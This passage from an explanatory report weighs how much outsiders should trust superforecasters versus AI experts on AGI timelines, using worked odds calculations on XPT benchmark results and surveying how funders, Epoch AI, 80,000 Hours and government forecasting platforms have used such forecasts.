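That seems right but incomplete. The charge of circularity gives an outsider who doesn't share Larsen's view of AI good reason to discount his opinion of superforecasters' reasoning, but not the benchmark results, which would be the same whatever he believed. If nobody has a track record on the whole question, his first argument also rules out deferring to AI specialists on the AGI date. It doesn't follow that outsiders should give that weight to their own opinions instead, an inference that, according to the reply, people make far too readily.

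Larsen also thinks that people should defer less in general. He argues that when everyone adjusts towards everyone else's views, they produce fewer new ideas, copy one another's mistakes, and can't explain their beliefs as clearly as the people who first held them.

A computer simulation in Huang's *Track Records* gives some support to this worry. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin, updates on the result with some error, and can see exactly how well everyone has predicted past tosses. In one version they rely only on their own tosses, and in the other they also average in the beliefs of those with the best records. The scientists who did this settled too early on the opinions of a few people. They ended up less accurate, and standing within the group became a poorer guide to who was right.

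The simulation is more relevant to forecasters than to outsiders. An outsider who collects no evidence about AI can defer without depriving anyone of information. But if superforecasters defer to one another or to a few well-known analysts, they may converge too soon. A sensible compromise, proposed in the reply to Larsen, is to argue from one's own view of the evidence but act partly on the views of others.

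### How four AI results change the odds

The same reply treated superforecasters as the starting point, agreed that their poor results on AI were a reason to move towards people with better results, and called for an estimate of how far to move. The four AI results from the XPT allow a rough estimate.

Suppose an outsider begins by thinking it three times as likely that the superforecasters have the better view of AI as that the experts do. On each test, the evidence is the probability that the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the superforecasters gave:

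- MATH: 21.4 / 9.3 = 2.3
- MMLU: 25 / 7.2 = 3.5
- QuALITY: 43.5 / 20.1 = 2.2
- Mathematical Olympiad: 8.6 / 2.3 = 3.7

The starting odds are 3 to 1 for the superforecasters. If the four results are independent, their ratios multiply to about 65, and the odds become 3 to 65, or about 1 to 22. If the results count as a single observation because language models produced all four, the typical ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, and the odds become roughly even.

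The outsider can then use the odds to combine the groups' AGI forecasts. For 2030, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and AI specialists gave 9%. If *w* is the weight on the superforecasters, the combined forecast is *w* × 1% + (1 − *w*) × 9%.

| How many independent results the four amount to | Odds, superforecasters to experts | Weight on superforecasters | Combined forecast for 2030 |
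|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 1 | 75% | 3.0% |
| One | About even | 51% | 4.9% |
| Two | 1 to 2.7 | 27% | 6.8% |
| Four | 1 to 22 | 4% | 8.6% |

Both groups made their predictions in 2022, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not a current forecast. If the outsider replaces the five AI specialists' 9% with the pooled XPT experts' 3%, the combined forecast is 2.0% with one independent result and 2.9% with four. For 2050, superforecasters gave 20.5% and AI specialists 46%, and the same weights produce 33% and 45%.

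The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. To still favour superforecasters after four independent results, an outsider must have started out trusting them more than 65 times as much as the experts. If the four results count as only one, trusting them more than 2.8 times as much is enough. Someone who thinks test scores have little to do with AGI could reasonably count the four as less than one result and keep most of the original weight on the superforecasters.

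The choice of questions matters too. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about hydrogen and carbon capture. An outsider should count those questions when judging how well people forecast technology in general, but has less reason to count them when judging how well superforecasters understand AI.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation includes only two views. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, so both may be wrong in the same direction. A third forecaster who had given 50% to each of the four results would beat the experts by about 31 to 1 if the results are independent and by 2.4 to 1 if they count as one. This advantage is nearly as large as the experts' advantage over the superforecasters. An average of 1% and 9% cannot exceed 9%, however strongly the evidence suggests that both are too low. To allow for this, an outsider has to decide how plausible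 the third view was before the results came in, and whom to trust about it.

### Who else an outsider could trust

AI researchers are the most obvious alternative to superforecasters. In their review of forecasters and experts, technicalities and colleagues suspected that knowledge of the field could help significantly in a complex area such as machine learning. The XPT results are consistent with that. Todd also finds that AI experts have recently done better than superforecasters, although they still underestimated the pace of progress, as AI researchers did in mathematics.

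Researchers may be biased in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that many people enter AI research because they already believe AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among others who believe it. Goldman raises the possibility that a whole field exaggerates its results to win funding. Neither bias would explain why the researchers' forecasts were too late, so an outsider shouldn't automatically add years to the researchers' dates to correct for these biases.

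Company leaders have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd finds that they were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well. They also know about their companies' unreleased systems.

But they profit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable company-sponsored report could still be right, but it was weak evidence that the drug was good, because such reports were likely to be favourable either way.

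The same reasoning applies to predictions of AGI. Suppose a company leader has a 95% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. An outsider who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI is near should raise that estimate only to 34% after hearing the announcement. If the chances were 60% and 20% for an independent analyst, the same announcement from the analyst should raise the outsider's estimate to 56%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why someone with a commercial interest can be right and still deserve little deference. An outsider learns more when company leaders say something that costs them money.

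That leaves individuals who predicted AI's progress well. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, described, though many readers thought it extreme. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

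If forecasters are picked out after they succeed, some of them will have been lucky. A comment under *Evaluating expertise* compares this to the stock market, where millions of people invest and a few are bound to get rich. If 1,000 people each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin for each one, about 31 will get all five right.

The problem is worse for AI because the predictions aren't independent. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 expected very fast progress, some for good reasons and others because they expect it of every technology. After two years of very fast progress, all 100 have excellent records on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Asking them more questions about the same two years won't reveal which of them had good reasons. Larsen noticed that the highest-ranked people he recognised in one AI forecasting contest were specialists in AI risk, but he said he was more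 likely to recognise such people and didn't know whether any superforecasters had taken part.

A forecaster is more convincing after being right in more than one period, about different things and in writing beforehand. Kokotajlo meets this standard to some extent, since his 2021 forecast and *AI 2027* have both done well on technology, though not on politics. Todd's forecasts were too slow in early 2025, but he identified two mistakes and reports that his forecasts were more accurate once he had corrected them. An outsider could give such people extra weight now, write down their names and predictions, and see how they do if AI progress slows, because a run of fast years can't test whether they can tell when progress will be fast.

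## How funders, advisers and governments have used the forecasts

Several funders and governments have turned to superforecasters, or to the methods that identified them, for guidance on AI. Public records show that they have paid for forecasts and quoted them, but there is much less evidence that a forecast changed a grant or a policy. Many of the documented uses concern how dangerous AI or biotechnology will be, rather than when AGI will arrive.

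### Two funders who consulted superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, hired Good Judgment to review Carlsmith's report on AI risk and to forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause human extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential. Open Philanthropy later noted that the review had come out, but named no grant that had changed because of it.

The best evidence of any effect is Carlsmith's own account. He moved only slightly towards the superforecasters, partly because he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. Such a small change can be consistent with taking superforecasters seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he put the risk at 5% and thought it 80% likely that superforecasters would give a lower figure. If a higher figure would have raised his estimate to 9%, then a lower one should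 reduce it only to 4%, because 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%.

The superforecasters had also given a higher probability than he did that the AI systems he was worried about would be feasible by 2070, but they put the chance of a resulting catastrophe by then at 1%, compared with his 5%. A funder who deferred to them on both questions would have expected powerful AI sooner but been less worried about it.

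The project had begun with the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that improved its understanding of AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, wrote that finding a mistake in the fund's views would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

Superforecasters were to check whether the fund judged entries fairly. Good Judgment would choose a panel of them to review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had not awarded it one, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000, with a limit of one such payment per question. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term events and called them "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

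This is a sensible use of their track record, because a jury needs good judgement and no stake in the verdict but doesn't need to know when AGI will arrive. Beckstead looked to technical experts for new answers, and thought even a small group of them could persuade the fund if they reached very different conclusions and explained why.

The contest rules also show how far the fund's beliefs would have had to move to change its thinking. The table compares these thresholds with the forecasts that Good Judgment's superforecasters finished in May 2023. The second column gives Beckstead's own probabilities.

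| Question | Beckstead's probability | A $500,000 prize for moving it to | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 12% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AGI, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | 6% |

Beckstead defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that changed the world as profoundly as that would. The superforecasters' questions may have been worded differently, and their 6% risk estimate covered catastrophes up to 2200. Still, adopting their numbers would have taken the fund past its threshold on risk but not on either of the AGI arrival dates, and their estimate for 2100 was the same as Beckstead's.

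None of this affected the fund's grants, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before the contest closed, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest that ended in May 2023. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, six entries shared $225,000, and judges emphasised how well an entry brought out considerations that changed their beliefs. This comes closer to documented influence, but of essays on judges rather than of superforecasters on grants.

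### When the choice of forecasters changes the answer

Matt Clancy's study of science funding shows more clearly what can depend on preferring superforecasters' estimates, though it concerns engineered pandemics rather than AGI dates. Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science is still good if new discoveries also make it easier to build deadly viruses. Leaving out the risk of extinction, he estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

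Extinction could reverse this result, and Clancy used XPT forecasts to estimate its yearly probability once such viruses become possible:

- The experts' forecasts imply 0.02286% a year. Faster science then does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare.
- The superforecasters' forecasts imply 0.00016% a year. The future would have to be worth about 20,000 to 100,000 years of present welfare before faster science did more harm than good.

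Clancy thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right and a 1 in 4 chance that the experts are. Someone who agrees with him should still use an expected risk of about 0.0058% a year (0.75 × 0.00016% + 0.25 × 0.02286%), which is 36 times the superforecasters' figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the experts are right. At that level, faster science would do net harm if the future were worth between several hundred and a few thousand years of present welfare.

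Clancy allows for a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. This leaves about a 6% chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He accepts that the losses in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he is reluctant to decide using a model that extends so far beyond historical experience. He recommends that funders pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

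The superforecasters' estimates contributed to a recommendation about what to fund, and Clancy explained how much he trusted them and why. He also said that his views aren't necessarily Open Philanthropy's, so the study isn't evidence that the foundation changed any of its funding.

### The weights that advisers gave

Advisers who compare AGI forecasts rarely state how much they trust each one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did so in a review of AI timelines. Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this problem, then averaged their answers. The review covered five forecasts based on judgement:

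| Source | Weight | AGI or transformative AI by 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Weighted combination | | 25% | 57% | 2045 |

Samotsvety and Metaculus together received 63% of the weight because most of the staff knew their work and had fairly high trust in their forecasting ability. The staff disagreed more about the survey, partly because they rated its methods differently. They also disagreed about how much to defer to Samotsvety, giving it individual weights from 0.24 to 0.55.

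These are mostly reasons to think that Metaculus and Samotsvety forecast well in general. Epoch AI notes that nobody knows how accurate Metaculus users are at long-term AI forecasting. Samotsvety's members were selected partly for doing well on Metaculus, so the two most heavily weighted sources share some of their evidence of skill. Epoch AI warns readers not to take the weights too literally. The sources also define the event differently.

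The weights matter more because the best forecasters disagree with one another, and an adviser who puts 40% of the weight on "top forecasters" still has to decide which ones. Epoch AI combined the forecasts by multiplying their odds, each raised to the power of its weight. For 2050, this gives odds of about 1.34 to 1, or 57%. If the XPT superforecasters' 2022 answers to the question about Nick Bostrom replaced Samotsvety's forecasts at the same weight, the combined probability would fall to about 40% for 2050, and from 25% to about 7% for 2030. The 2030 figure falls so far partly because a forecast of 1% sharply pulls down the combined odds.

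In his March 2025 review of expert forecasts for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd treated the XPT's superforecasters as one of five groups, along with company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus and Samotsvety. He gave the groups no numerical weights. The superforecasters had given a 25% chance that AI would meet four conditions by 2048. Todd objected that they had answered before ChatGPT was released, lacked expertise in AI, and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power. Samotsvety had engaged much more with AI, but Todd noted that it was also selected for interest in the subject.

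Todd put some weight on every group's forecasts and concluded that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it much later. He preferred to judge the question from the technical evidence, so he used the forecasts mainly to show that early AGI was within the range of expert opinion. That requires much less trust in superforecasters than adopting their date would.

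### Government forecasting platforms

Governments have adopted the methods of forecasting tournaments more readily than superforecasters' opinions about AGI. The best-known example is Cosmic Bazaar, which the British government launched in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. According to *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the loss of Arctic sea ice and the fall in covid rates. In its first year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 took part regularly, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. Forecasters could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy.

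The British forecasting platform Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that was starting to collaborate with it. The two programmes asked their separate groups identical questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. INFER's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Cosmic Bazaar's results are secret, so it may have asked about AGI without outsiders knowing. A former intelligence officer wrote in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* that it was probably still too early to assess the platform's effect.

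INFER grew out of Foretell, a project at Georgetown University, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. RAND is a research organisation that advises the US government, among others. In May 2025 RAND (2025) still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but the programme has since closed. Over its lifetime, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, according to the initiative's archive.

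The initiative introduced the subject of AI by asking whether America's advantage would grow or shrink. One of its forecasting questions was whether the US government would pass a law regulating AI before 2026. Questions like that suit forecasters with a track record on political questions, and they resolve soon enough for officials to see who was right. The 409 questions may also include one about AGI, but the initiative did not present its work on AI as being about AGI.

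Most people on these platforms were not superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project's sense. Many were officials or volunteers who might build a good record by taking part. The platforms therefore show that governments value scored forecasts, but provide almost no evidence that governments defer to superforecasters about AGI.

Getting even well-scored forecasts to decision-makers has been difficult. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that earlier American attempts to make crowd forecasting a regular part of intelligence work had failed for bureaucratic reasons. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says one reason was that analysts had little to gain from taking part, because a bad forecast might embarrass them and a good one might be forgotten. Another was that senior officials wanted forecasts explained and were unwilling to act on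 a number alone.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that American intelligence agencies give policymakers a simple way to request forecasts, and later review how those forecasts influenced decisions. Such reviews would supply most of the evidence that is now missing. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition to make forecasts easier to use. According to *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, entrants received forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template for government advice. The organiser had in mind an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

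### Official citations are hard to find

Public reports, testimony and strategies from 2025 and 2026 contain very little evidence that governments rely on the XPT or LEAP. Officials may read the forecasts without citing them, so the forecasts could still have had some influence. Commentators often quote superforecasters' AGI dates, but that doesn't show that the dates guide policy.

The clearest citation is in a report from RAND, which isn't a government body. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), aimed largely at US policymakers, cites both LEAP and Todd's review. It reports that LEAP's median expert expected AI to be a "technology of the century" by 2040. It also reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by then, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The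 report uses LEAP mainly to show how much informed people disagree, and it doesn't adopt LEAP's date for AGI.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for a range of possible futures. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for AGI in the same way. They argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. A forecast of how AGI's arrival date would change under different policies would be more useful.

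The British government has also used scenarios. In July 2026 its science office published five for how AI might develop by 2030, from slower progress than expected to a rapid takeoff, so that officials could test policies against each (Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026)). Officials can run these tests without deciding whose date to trust, but to divide a limited budget among the scenarios, a department needs some idea of how likely each one is.

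### The case for a shared set of probabilities

Karger argues that the forecasts can be useful even if nobody defers to them. He says policymakers already rely on forecasts but usually leave them unstated. When a congressional committee debates the risks of AI, for example, its members assume that the risks are large enough to matter without saying how large. If the forecasts of superforecasters and experts are public, people can say how far they disagree with each group and what they think it has missed. Karger accepts that both groups might be wrong.

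Karger compares this with inflation, for which American economists have surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s. The comparison works well for tracking how opinion changes but less well for accuracy, because economists soon find out what inflation was and can correct their methods, while AGI forecasters may wait decades. He thinks there is less evidence so far that crowd forecasts help with decisions than there is for forecasts from models whose workings officials understand.

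People who compare forecasts can also discover that they disagree about something other than what they thought. In FRI's 80-hour discussion of AI risk, the two sides were far apart on the chance of catastrophe by 2100. But over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of an AI disaster at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%, where disaster included human extinction, or the loss of at least half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come. A policymaker who heard only the skeptics' figure of about 0.1% for this century might wrongly conclude that they considered AI safe.

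The same thing can happen with AGI dates when a headline reports a median. Gizmodo's 2025 article *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that LEAP's experts gave only a 23% chance of the rapid progress that company leaders predicted by 2030. The figure came from the question that FRI had misdescribed, so it wasn't the probability of rapid progress.

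Even if 23% had been a probability, it would have been a poor reason to relax. Todd argues by analogy that nobody should board an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode just because the other 70% say it won't. Gizmodo told readers that superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI before, but didn't mention this in the headline.

The wording of a question can make a date look even more reassuring. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. People can therefore quote the later date to delay action or the earlier one to cause alarm.

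### What a planner needs to know

The median may be the wrong figure for a planner to use. In the LEAP forecasts from spring 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, but the same forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on preparations for AGI, such as training inspectors and rehearsing for emergencies. If AGI arrives by 2039 and the government is unprepared, the damage will be $10 billion greater. If AGI arrives later, the government will have time to prepare anyway. Now compare two forecasts with the same median:

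| | Median date | Chance of AGI by 2039 | Expected saving from preparing now | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 2050 | 20% | $2 billion | Yes |
| Second forecast | 2050 | 2% | $0.2 billion | No |

The preparations are worthwhile if the chance of AGI by 2039 is above 10%. A government that distrusts the experts' forecast of 20% should therefore still prepare unless it thinks the true figure is less than half that. Nobody can check such probabilities, but the threshold makes this less of a problem, because the government only has to judge whether the true figure is above or below 10%. The damage estimate may be just as uncertain, though. If the extra damage were only $3 billion, preparing now would be worthwhile only if the chance of AGI by 2039 were above 33%.

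A planner who preferred superforecasters would have trouble finding their probability for 2039, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that survey gives their median year instead. Their median is slightly earlier than the experts', but that doesn't show how likely they think a very early arrival is. A funder commissioning new forecasts could ask for the probability of arrival by the date its preparations would be ready.

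Other decisions depend less on AGI arriving early. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust education and employment policy once they see AI affecting jobs, but should base safety measures on what AI can do. They also recommend deciding in advance which events would prompt a change of plan. Their examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research.

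Waiting for such a signal costs less than acting on every early forecast, but it works only if the government can prepare in the time between the signal and AGI. If training the inspectors takes six years and AGI arrives two years after the signal, the inspectors will be ready four years too late.
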